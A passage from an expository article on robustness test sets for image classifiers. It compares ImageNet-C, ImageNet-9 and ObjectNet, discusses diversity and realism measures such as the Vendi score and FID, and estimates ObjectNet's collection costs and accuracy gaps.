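Adding more paintings would not remove this limit, because it concerns the number of factors. Every style also comes from a painting, so test makers who want a backpack with the surface of real leather would need a different source of textures.

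### ImageNet-C has a different limit

Zhang and colleagues' explanation does not strictly apply to ImageNet-C, because ImageNet-C's makers extracted almost nothing from other images. Frost is the closest thing to an extracted attribute. TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.frost* lists five stored frost pictures, so software that uses them can show frost only as it appears in those five.

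For the other corruptions, new values are very easy to produce. A program can add noise at any strength, and Hendrycks and Dietterich used five levels per corruption because real corruptions vary in intensity. They also applied every corruption at every level to every photograph, so ImageNet-C has every planned combination and is the most complete of the three sets in that respect.

ImageNet-C varies only image quality, so a good score on it is weak evidence about how a model handles unusual backgrounds or materials. Zhang and colleagues tested this with DeepAugment, a way of altering training images to make a network more robust. DeepAugment lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 81.7 to 70.3, but the network's accuracy on ImageNet-D fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. Three other training methods gave the same pattern. However, Zhang and colleagues had chosen the ImageNet-D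 images partly because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, so networks of the same design were bound to score low, which may hide real differences between them.

### Measuring diversity

Counting values and pairings does not show how different they look. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that needs only the images and a rule for how similar any two of them are, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The researcher puts the similarities of *n* images in an *n*-by-*n* table, divides every entry by *n*, and computes the table's eigenvalues, $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_n$. These are numbers that add up to 1. Roughly speaking, they show how evenly the collection is spread over independent kinds of image. The score is

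$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

with $0 \log 0$ taken as 0. For *n* identical images the score is 1, and for *n* completely different images it is *n*, so one can read it as the effective number of different images.

Friedman and Dieng illustrate the score with coloured shapes. Two items have a similarity of 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. The same rule works for objects and backgrounds. The dog on a lawn and the fish in a tank have nothing in common, so together they score 2. Adding the two recombined images gives this table:

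| | Dog, lawn | Dog, tank | Fish, lawn | Fish, tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog, lawn** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Dog, tank** | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Fish, lawn** | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Fish, tank** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Dividing by 4 gives eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so the score is about 2.83. Doubling the number of images has raised the effective number by only 41%.

If $m$ photographs share no objects or backgrounds, pairing every object with every background raises the score from $m$ to $2m \times 2^{-1/m}$, which is always less than double. If the 4,050 photographs in ImageNet-9 had nothing in common, they would score 4,050, and all 16.4 million pairings would score about 8,099. By this measure, recombination adds some diversity, but very little per new image.

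The score depends on the rule for similarity. If two images counted as similar only when both object and background matched, every pairing would be completely new, and the score would be 16.4 million. The formula doesn't specify how much a new pairing of old parts should count, so the researcher has to decide. In practice, researchers usually compute similarity from a neural network's features, so the score depends on what the network learned to distinguish.

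A simpler measure, the average dissimilarity over all pairs of images, does not rise when existing images are recombined. In the dog and fish example it is 0.5 both before and after the new images are added, counting each image's comparison with itself. It also changes little as a large collection grows. Ten completely different images score 0.9, and a hundred score 0.99. Su and colleagues report that the average distance between pairs is the most commonly used measure of its type in research on text, and that several alternatives did better in their tests.

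The Vendi score does not measure whether images are correct, so a collection of random smears could score very high. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score together with a measure of quality. The score also cannot show which real conditions are missing from a test set.

Recall and coverage address that gap by comparing the test set with a reference set of real photographs. Both treat each image as a point in a network's feature space. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) defines coverage using a ball around each reference photograph that reaches as far as, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour in the reference set. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one test image. If 600 of 1,000 balls contain a test image, coverage is 60%.

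For recall, the researcher draws the balls around the test images and counts the reference photographs that fall inside any of them. One odd test image, far from all the others, gets an enormous ball, which can take in many photographs that look nothing like it. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) introduced coverage partly because of this sensitivity to outliers, and also found that recall could fail to detect when whole kinds of image were missing. (Fréchet Inception Distance, a better-known comparison of two image collections, combines realism and diversity in a single number.)

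A serious drawback of coverage for robustness tests is that adding an image raises it only if the image is close to a reference photograph. An image of a bench in a swimming pool is probably far from every ordinary photograph of a bench, so it would not raise coverage, even though robustness tests need such images. Coverage can also rise when it should fall. *Enhancing Stability in Training Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks via Selective Data Matching* (2021) describes image generators whose coverage improved after researchers made the training images much less diverse, and leaves open whether a flaw in the measure was the cause.

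None of these measures separately captures how much the images within a class differ. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) measured this in *Diversity and Diffusion* as the mean squared distance of each image's CLIP features from the class average. ImageNet's photographs scored 2.98 × 10⁻⁵. Three sets that they generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored between 1.23 and 2.49 × 10⁻⁵, and the set with a different prompt for every image scored highest. The model is now old, but the comparison shows an advantage of reusing photographs, since the test set also gets the variety of objects and poses that photographers happened to record. However, a high score is not always good, because a picture of the wrong object would also raise it.

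The evidence on diversity measures is discouraging. *Position* (2025) tested existing measures of realism and diversity for generated data with simple checks, and every measure failed many of them. Su and colleagues found that 21 measures could give substantially different scores to the same data. They worked with text and simulated data, so their ranking may not hold for images. A claim that one test set is more diverse than another should at least come with the measure, the features and any reference set used.

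### The case for changing one thing at a time

A narrow test set can show what caused an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made ImageNet-P, in which each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames with small changes, such as a slight tilt or a shift of one pixel. They count how often a classifier changes its answer along the sequence. The frames are nearly identical, so each sequence has very little diversity. Their similarity also means that if the answer changes as the picture tilts, the tilt is probably the cause.

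Researchers still use ImageNet-C in this way. *SwordBench* (2026) compares the corruptions one at a time and finds that CLIP's accuracy starts to drop visibly at the third severity level for Gaussian noise and at the fourth for shot noise. It omits the fifth level because that level changes the images too drastically. A set of varied, difficult photographs could not give thresholds like these.

ImageNet-9 is the clearest example. Xiao and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on ImageNet's photographs of the nine classes in ImageNet-9.

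| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same (another background from the same class) | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand (a background from a random class) | 76.3% | 75.6% |

Between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, where the main change is the class of the background, the network trained on the nine classes lost 14.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the network trained on all of ImageNet lost only 6.0. This suggests that the first network depends more on the background's class. Testing only on the original photographs and Mixed-Rand would not have revealed this difference, because both networks lost about 20 points between those two sets.

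The network trained on all of ImageNet lost most of its points earlier, between the original photographs and Mixed-Same, where its accuracy fell by 13.9 points compared with 6.4 for the other network. This drop is harder to interpret because Mixed-Same images have cut-and-paste artefacts as well as backgrounds that suit the class but not necessarily the particular animal or vehicle.

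## Does it matter that the images look unrealistic?

A classifier may fail on a dog pasted in front of a fish tank because of the new background, which is what the test is meant to detect, or because of artefacts of the pasting, such as a fringe of grass left around the paws from the original photo. The brushwork in a stylised image raises the same problem. Changing the background or texture always introduces artefacts, so a single accuracy figure cannot separate their effect from the effect of the change itself.

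### Separating the background from the pasting

Xiao and colleagues use the Mixed-Same images in ImageNet-9 to control for the effect of pasting, and call the further drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand the background gap.

The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet lost 19.9 percentage points of accuracy between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, in which the background's class is random. It lost 13.9 of those points on the control images, which were also edited but kept the background's class, and only the other 6.0 when the class was randomized. Anyone who compared only the originals with Mixed-Rand would have attributed more than three times as much of the loss to the background's class as the control supports.

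The control can also change how two networks compare. These are four of the ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues tested:

| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Lost before the class is random | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 (small) | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 21.3 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 13.9 | 6.0 |
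| Wide ResNet-50x2 | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 8.7 |

EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet images (77.2% and 77.6%), and they lose similar amounts of accuracy in the first step. But EfficientNet-B0's background gap is twice as large as ResNet-50's.

Another result from the same study suggests that unfamiliar edges don't account for all 13.9 points. Xiao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9. The one trained on original photographs got 73.8% of the Mixed-Same test images right, and the one trained on Mixed-Same images got 74.4%. If unfamiliarity were the whole explanation, training on pasted images should have helped more. Pasted images may contain less usable information, because some cut-outs lose part of the object and the scenery no longer suits the particular animal. The comparison is imperfect, though, because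 Xiao and colleagues checked cut-outs by hand only for the test images, so the second network was trained on poorer cut-outs.

The subtraction also assumes that pasting does equal harm in both versions. A fringe of grass left around a pasted dog is hard to see on the lawn from another dog image but obvious against water. If the fringe does more harm where it is more visible, it accounts for part of the 6.0 points.

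Removing the original object from a background also leaves a region whose size is a clue to the class, since some kinds of object usually fill more of the picture than others. Xiao and colleagues measured this effect with a network trained only on objects against black, so it could not have learned to use scenery. It classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, when guessing would give 11%. A network trained on Mixed-Rand images got about 15%. Leaving a black silhouette instead of a rectangle also reveals the object's outline. A network trained on photographs of the nine classes scored 55.8% with silhouettes and 34.0% with black rectangles.

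Mixed-Same does not fully cancel the size clue. The filled-in region in its backgrounds is typical in size for the correct class, while the region in a Mixed-Rand background is typical in size for a random class. Some of the background gap could therefore come from size rather than scenery, though the 15% result suggests that this part is small.

### When an unrealistic image is good enough

An experiment can use very artificial pictures and still show what a classifier relies on, as long as people can still recognise the object and the conditions being compared share the same artefacts.

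Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used a design in which nobody pastes anything. They took ImageNet photographs for which paid workers had outlined the objects, and added random noise either to the object or to everything around it. Neither picture looks natural, but both contain the same kind of noise. If noise on the object does more damage than noise on the background, the network was relying more on the object. They define relative foreground sensitivity as

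$$RFS = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

where $a_{bg}$ is accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{fg}$ is accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar{a}$ is the average of the two. A network that scores 80% and 60% has an average of 70%, so its sensitivity is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. The denominator is there because a network that gets nearly everything right, or nearly everything wrong, has little room for a gap. The result lies between −1 and 1.

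Moayeri and colleagues used seven strengths of noise, with ten random draws at each. Because a large region receives more total noise than a small one, they repeated the analysis with the total held equal and got similar results. ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image, designed to cause errors) had the lowest relative sensitivity to the object. This was unexpected because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds with vulnerability to such attacks. A realistic test set would have been no better at revealing the ResNets' low sensitivity to the object.

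Geirhos and colleagues first tested people and networks on black silhouettes and line drawings of objects, and the networks did much worse. But the networks had never been trained on such pictures, so the missing texture and the unfamiliar look were both possible explanations. They then used cue-conflict images. The strange look of these images should make the shape and the texture both harder to recognise, and the test compares which of the two a network chooses in the same picture. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images mostly chose the shape, so it was possible for a network to recognise the shapes in these images.

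A network trained on stylised images can also recognise real ones. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 only on Stylized-ImageNet, and its top-5 accuracy was higher on ordinary photographs (82.6%) than on stylised images (79.0%).

Critics of cue-conflict images mostly object to what the images mix together, not to how odd they look. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture also brings in colour and local shapes such as contours, so a model that gives the "texture" answer may not be relying on texture. A more realistic image of a cat with elephant skin would have the same defect if it also carried over the elephant's colour. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also criticises later alternatives, including the suppression tests by Burgert and colleagues, and proposes a new set of images and a new score called REFINED-BIAS.

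The evidence that people can recognise the objects in ImageNet-9's pasted images is indirect. Because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet photographs, Xiao and colleagues conclude that networks seem to rely on backgrounds more than people do. Testing people on the pasted images would support this conclusion better.

### When realism is needed

Test images need to be realistic when the score is meant to predict accuracy in use. Suppose a company wants to know how often the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 will correctly identify objects in unusual places. Its accuracy on Mixed-Rand is 76.3%, but those images contain pasted objects, which real photographs of such places do not. If 13.9 points of the drop from 96.2% came entirely from the way the images were made, and the background gap carried over unchanged to real photographs, accuracy would be 96.2 − 6.0 = 90.2%. The predicted error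 rate is then anywhere from 10% to 24%, and ImageNet-9 can't show which figure is closer. The complaint by Zhang and colleagues that the older sets are not realistic is a serious objection to using them this way.

Even with realistic pictures, the company could not forecast the model's accuracy without knowing how common unusual scenes are. If one picture in twenty shows an unusual scene, the two figures imply similar overall accuracies, 95.2% and 95.9%, but the choice between them matters a great deal if half do.

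A small background gap doesn't predict high accuracy on ordinary photographs either. The network that Xiao and colleagues trained on Mixed-Rand images had almost no gap, scoring 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. But it scored 73.2% on original photographs, while the network trained on originals scored 86.0%. The network trained on originals would be better for ordinary use, even though it depends heavily on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use backgrounds too, and may need them when an object is blurred.

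### Asking people what looks real

The most direct way to measure realism is to ask people whether they are looking at a photograph. The largest such study up to 2023, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023), collected 207,000 answers about 41 generators from over 1,000 paid participants. Each participant saw one image at a time, either a generated image or a real one from the generator's training set, and said whether it was real or fake. The share of wrong answers is called the human error rate. If half the images are real, guessing gives 50%, so a generator that scores near 50% produces images that people cannot tell from real ones.

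One concern for robustness tests is that people might call a photograph fake merely because its content is unusual. Stein and colleagues checked this with 2,000 real images from each collection, each judged by about 13 people. On ImageNet, the correlation between an image's rarity and the share of people who called it fake was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. They found small positive correlations in a collection of bedroom pictures, but these came from a few computer-rendered scenes included among the photographs, which participants were right to suspect.

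This is good evidence that people can judge realism separately from familiarity, at least for moderately unusual pictures. It is weaker evidence for very strange ones, because the rarity score is defined only for images close enough to the rest of the collection. With one of the two feature networks that Stein and colleagues used, 18% of the ImageNet photographs had no score, and a picture of a bench in a swimming pool might well have been among them.

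### Fréchet Inception Distance

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers usually report Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images. They run both through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and record 2,048 features for each image. For each collection they compute the average of every feature and a covariance matrix, a table of how much the features vary and how they vary together. As Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, give it, the distance is

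$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the averages and covariance matrix of the real images, $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those of the images under test, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Lower means more alike. The formula treats each collection as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points, and for this reason *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient stand-in for a distance between features and not an exact distance between the images.

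With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the two sets' averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose one feature responds to rippling water. Its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 2 across the reference photographs, while the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 1 across a set of flawless photographs of benches in swimming pools. The distance is 5² + 1² = 26. If a second set shows benches badly pasted into parks, and their jagged edges shift some other feature by the same amounts, its distance is also 26, even though the first set consists of real photographs and the second of obvious fakes.

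FID depends on how closely images resemble ImageNet's, which is a serious defect when judging a robustness test set, whose images are supposed to be different. A high FID may mean that the images look wrong, or that the makers succeeded in finding unusual scenes. Earlier studies, summarised in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), found that FID also changes with how well the mix of classes in the generated images matches ImageNet's, which makes it misleading for collections such as human faces.

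Keeping the content fixed should make it harder to confuse familiarity with realism. *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rendered the same image at three levels of realism. FID was among the measures that best followed the perceived differences.

Small samples also inflate FID. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared two separate sets of real images from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures. The FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. Each version of ImageNet-9 has only 4,050 test images, so its FID would be inflated even if every image were perfectly realistic.

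### Criticisms and replacements

Stein and colleagues found that FID often ranks generators differently from how people do. On ImageNet, diffusion models (the type that includes Stable Diffusion) fooled people most often, but generative adversarial networks, an older type, often had better FIDs. Except on CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, they found no strong correlation between human error rates and any common measure based on Inception-v3. This may be partly because Inception-v3 responds mainly to whichever object determines its classification. In bedroom pictures it responded mainly to a single item, so a flaw elsewhere might barely affect the score.

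Recent results show that images can get a good FID without looking realistic. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until the averages and covariances of their features approached ImageNet's. The pictures still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 real ImageNet photographs. FID uses only averages and covariances, so no other difference affects the score. Yang and colleagues trained generators to minimise FID directly and reached 0.72, compared with 1.68 for ImageNet's own validation photographs. By this measure, the generated images are closer to ImageNet than real photographs are. People who compared pairs of images in the same study disagreed, choosing the real photograph more often even against the best generator.

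FID also depends on the reference collection. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and increased the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, which generally improved the images according to an automatic quality score. FID also improved when the reference was either of two face collections, but it got worse when the reference was ImageNet or either of two other varied collections. For those varied collections, FID was more closely tied to how much of the reference the generated images covered than to the quality of each image. Lee and Pak studied six collections and one old generator, so the exact pattern may not generalise, but ImageNet is the usual reference for the test sets discussed here.

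Researchers have proposed several replacements, and they change different parts of the calculation.

| Measure | Main change from FID | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | Takes features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels | Stein and colleagues found much better agreement with people |
| CMMD | Uses CLIP's features and drops the Gaussian assumption | According to *M3-Score* (2026), it behaved consistently in cases where FID contradicted people |
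| FDr⁶ | Averages over six networks, with real validation photographs set to 1 | Yang and colleagues report 1.89 for their best generator |
| ZID | Combines six statistics, and indicates whether the images vary too much or too little | Chen reports 17.2 for the noise images and 0.86 for real photographs |

FDr⁶ puts real photographs back ahead of generated ones, in agreement with the human comparisons. Yang and colleagues say that it still depends on the choice of networks, keeps the Gaussian assumption, and should not replace human judgement. Changing the network solves only part of the problem, since Lee and Pak found the same dependence on the reference collection with DINOv2. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) argues that most replacements still produce a single number, which hides where two collections differ. It proposes splitting the Fréchet distance into shares for separate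 directions in feature space and naming those directions. In a robustness test, this might show whether a high score came from water or from jagged edges, if the network's features distinguish the two.

All of these measures still compare a test set with a reference collection, so they would probably place the image of a bench in a swimming pool far from ImageNet. A fair reference would be a large collection of real photographs of benches in swimming pools, but a researcher who had one would not need the synthetic images.

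## What does photographing objects on request achieve, and what does it cost?

Researchers can pay people to take new photographs. These have no pasted edges or painted textures, and the researchers can still decide what should vary between pictures. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected 50,000 photographs this way for *ObjectNet*, as many as ImageNet has for validation, showing 313 kinds of household object in people's homes.

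### From request to photograph

Barbu and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, who scanned a QR code to continue the task on their phones. Each photograph then took five steps:

1. The phone listed ten kinds of object in a few words each. The worker picked one that was in the home, or asked for ten others.
2. The software drew at random a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a viewpoint (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of 50 rotations of the object.
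3. An animation showed a rectangular box turning from the object's usual position to the required one. Labels on the box marked, for example, the front and top of a chair. A second animation showed where to hold the camera.
4. The worker took the object to the room, posed it and photographed it, with the box overlaid on the camera's view as a guide.
5. The worker confirmed that the picture showed the right kind of object and was not too blurry.

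The researchers showed workers no example pictures, because workers might then have looked for an object like the one pictured. They made an exception for forks and spoons, supplying rough sketches because people disagreed so much about how to label the sides. Workers matched the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees. They had no instructions for keeping an object in an awkward position, so some held it and others propped it up.

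The kinds of object photographed depended on what people owned, so they were not random. The software offered under-represented classes more often to keep the most common objects from filling the set. The classes averaged about 160 photographs each, with a standard deviation of 44.

### Why the room has to be random

Suppose that 80% of the frying pans in web photographs are in kitchens, but only 4% of the pillows. The value of a kitchen as a clue follows from Bayes' rule:

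$$\frac{P(\text{pan} \mid \text{kitchen})}{P(\text{pillow} \mid \text{kitchen})} = \frac{P(\text{kitchen} \mid \text{pan})}{P(\text{kitchen} \mid \text{pillow})} \times \frac{P(\text{pan})}{P(\text{pillow})}$$

If pans and pillows are equally common, a kitchen in the picture makes a pan 20 times as likely as a pillow, before the classifier has used any information about the object. When the software picks one of four rooms at random, 25% of the pans and 25% of the pillows are in kitchens. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the room gives no information about the object. A classifier trained on web photographs still associates objects with rooms, but those associations no longer help it identify the object.

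ImageNet-9's Mixed-Rand images also break the link between object and background, but they do it by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. A pillow photographed in a kitchen is lit by the kitchen's light and casts a shadow on the real floor, so researchers don't have to control for the effects of pasting.

Paying people to take new pictures does not have this effect without the random draw. Barbu and colleagues note that several earlier collections also asked people for new recordings but let them choose the setting, and they chose whatever was convenient.

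Random assignment also controls only the properties that the software assigns. The worker decided where in the room to put the object and how much clutter to leave around it. Some kinds of object are more likely to be in someone's hand, and some usually have a particular colour, so hands and colours can still be clues to what the object is. Rotation remains partly linked to the object because some things are hard to balance on a corner.

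### Almost half the photographs were unusable

The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, about 16 each. Barbu and colleagues had every one checked by hand and kept 50,000, so they discarded about 48%.

The most common fault, found in 23% of the images, was photographing a picture of the object on a screen, which many workers did when they did not have the object itself. These pictures are generally very easy for models, perhaps because the images on the screens came from the web, as ImageNet's did. Shared sites that employ many Mechanical Turk workers produced 20% of the images, and the same backgrounds would have recurred across workers there. About 10% showed the wrong room, a face or other private information. These shares add up to more than 48% because some photographs had more than one fault.

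The checkers had instructions to reject only clear violations. Stricter checking would probably have made the test easier by removing objects that are hard to recognise. This could have let in wrong labels, but Barbu and colleagues found that workers tended to get either nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, so a puzzling photograph from a reliable worker probably shows the requested object.

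### What it cost

Barbu and colleagues do not give a total cost, but they estimate that each object took about 1.5 minutes and that workers earned about 10 dollars an hour. The rest is arithmetic:

- 95,824 photographs × 1.5 minutes ≈ 2,400 hours
- 2,400 hours × 10 dollars ≈ 24,000 dollars
- 24,000 dollars ÷ 50,000 photographs ≈ 48 cents per photograph kept

This assumes that workers were paid for rejected photographs. If they were not, wages come to about $12,500, or 25 cents per photograph kept. Neither estimate includes the cost of building the platform, Mechanical Turk's fees or the cost of checking the photographs. If a checker spent ten seconds on each photograph, one pass through all 95,824 would take another 266 hours. Generated images often need human checking too.

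The price per usable image is higher for a researcher who wants to test a classifier trained on ImageNet. Only 113 of ObjectNet's classes are also ImageNet classes, and they contain 18,574 of the photographs, so the same 24,000 dollars works out to about 1.29 dollars per image.

These sums are small for a research laboratory, and Barbu and colleagues suggest collecting a new ObjectNet regularly so that researchers cannot gradually tune their models to the old one. But extending a test set is harder with photography than with software. A short program can add a new corruption to ImageNet-C, while adding a fifth room to ObjectNet, with as many photographs as each of the other four, would take 12,500 more usable photographs and about 6,000 dollars in wages.

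### The drop in accuracy

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). On the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, both top-1 and top-5 accuracy were 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. Seven people who named the objects in the photographs got about 95% right, though Barbu and colleagues call this result preliminary.

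They then asked how much each of the three assigned properties contributed to the drop. For each class, they ranked the rooms from best to worst by how well a ResNet-152 did, then averaged these rankings over the classes. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. They conclude that the three properties explain much of the drop.

This method exaggerates the differences, because some room will always come out best by luck. Suppose a class has 40 photographs in each room and the network's true accuracy is 30% in all of them. The measured accuracy in each room then has a standard deviation of

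$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{40}} \approx 7.2 \text{ points}$$

and the highest and lowest of four such measurements differ by about 2.06 standard deviations on average, or 15 points. That is as large as the gap reported for rooms. The same calculation for three viewpoints gives about 11 points. Chance has less effect in classes that the network almost always or almost never recognises, so it may not account for the whole gap, but the figure for rooms is weak evidence that the room matters. A better method would be to choose each class's best and worst rooms using half the photographs and measure the gap on the other half.

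None of this affects the overall drop in accuracy, which does not depend on any ranking. But it weakens the claim that accuracy mostly returns to its ImageNet level if one keeps only the better conditions, because choosing conditions by their results raises accuracy even when the conditions make no difference.

Another possible explanation is that phone pictures of household objects are too unlike the images the networks were trained on. Barbu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layer of a ResNet-152 on part of ObjectNet. The dataset's licence forbids anyone else to train on it.

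| Training photographs per class | Accuracy, 113 shared classes | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

An earlier study found that eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average across eleven other datasets, so a gain of 10 points looks small. The comparison is loose because the earlier gains were measured from one training image per class, whereas the ResNet-152 had already learned the 113 shared classes from ImageNet. Still, if unfamiliar-looking pictures were the main problem, training on 64 examples per class should probably have raised accuracy above 50%.

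### Isolating the object

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the test mixed two tasks, picking out the labelled object and recognising it. Most ImageNet photographs show one object, often in close-up, but a photograph taken in someone's kitchen may show several. If the label is "banana", a classifier that names the kettle beside it has made a different kind of mistake from one that takes the banana for a snake. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran the classifiers on the boxed areas alone.

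Accuracy on the boxed objects was 10 to 15 points higher than the figures Barbu and colleagues had published for whole photographs, which leaves a drop of about 25 to 35 points. When Borji ran his own code on both versions, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher with the boxes, but his scores for whole photographs were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average over several altered copies of each test image. He calculates that adding 30 points to the best published result would still leave a gap of at least 15 points. The effect was very large for some classes, such as bananas, where accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

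The boxes show that a large part of the original drop depended on what surrounded the object, but they do not show that clutter caused it. Cropping to a box removes the other objects, but it also removes most of the room and makes the object larger in the picture. The room is one of the nuisance factors that ObjectNet is supposed to test, so some of the accuracy that Borji recovered may come from removing the effect that Barbu and colleagues wanted to measure. In practice, nobody draws a box around the object before an image is classified.

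The two papers differ on how cluttered the photographs are. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly central and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds as fairly clear. Borji reports that hands cover part of the object in many images, that some objects are hard to make out in dim light, and that a few labels are wrong, including those for a pillow and a skirt. He found that some classes are easy to confuse, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags. He also questions the 95% figure for people, because listing the objects in a scene is a different task from naming one isolated object. The highest score a model could realistically reach on ObjectNet is therefore somewhat uncertain.

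### How newer models score

The gap has narrowed a lot since 2019. The scores below come from linear probes, in which researchers leave a trained network unchanged and train one final layer on ImageNet. The first five rows are from *DINOv3* (2025), and the last is from *Xray-Visual Models* (2026).

| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% | 20.9 |
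| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 71.9% | 16.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% | 10.5 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 9.4 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 80.2% | 9.1 |
| Xray | 89.3% | 83.8% | 5.5 |

ObjectNet separates these networks much better than ImageNet does. Their scores span more than 17 points on ObjectNet but no more than 2 on ImageNet. DINOv2 and DINOv3 differ by about one point on ImageNet and nearly 13 on ObjectNet, a gap that anyone choosing between them on ImageNet accuracy alone would miss.

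The differences in the table are not strictly comparable with the 40 to 45 points reported in 2019. Barbu and colleagues compared the same 113 classes in both sets, while the ImageNet column here covers all 1,000. The shared classes are slightly harder than average, so the differences would probably be a little smaller if the ImageNet column covered only those classes.

The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores also depends on how the network is tested. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports scores for the same PEcore network without training on ImageNet, by matching each picture to the names of the classes as CLIP does. The network gets 88.2% on ObjectNet's shared classes and 85.4% on ImageNet, so the gap reverses. One possible reason is that matching to names avoids the associations between objects and scenes that a final layer picks up when trained on ImageNet. Another is that ObjectNet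 may be easier because it has fewer wrong answers to choose from, if the network chooses among only 113 names for ObjectNet but 1,000 for ImageNet.

In 2019, Barbu and colleagues saw no sign of the gap closing. They expected the benefit of more training data to level off and thought models might need larger changes in design. That forecast has not held up well. PEcore, for example, learned from 5.4 billion images with text, several thousand times as many images as in ImageNet's training set. Network size and training method also changed, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

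A collection of billions of web images could also include some of ObjectNet's own photographs, which have been public since 2019. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this and put a one-pixel red border around every image, which researchers remove before testing. The border lets people recognize ObjectNet images in a training set, but only if they look for it.

*DINOv3* misleadingly groups ObjectNet with ImageNet-A as sets of "deliberately-chosen difficult examples". Unlike the makers of ImageNet-A, Barbu and colleagues did not use a classifier to choose ObjectNet's photographs, so a low score on ObjectNet cannot result from such selection.

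### Real photographs have narrow limits too

ObjectNet's main advantage over images recombined from ImageNet is the variety of its objects and rooms. Almost every usable photograph shows an object that a worker owned, in a home that appears in at most a few other pictures, and none of the photographs came from an existing dataset.

ObjectNet is much narrower in the properties that Barbu and colleagues controlled. Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations give 600 combinations for a typical object. ObjectNet has about 160 photographs per class, so it can contain at most 27% of these combinations, usually with one photograph of each. It also has only four kinds of background, compared with 468 in ImageNet-D.

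Benches are one of the 313 classes, but all four rooms are indoors, so ObjectNet has no photographs of a bench in a swimming pool, on a beach or in snow. Photographing these scenes would mean sending people to the right places with a bench, which would cost far more than 48 cents.

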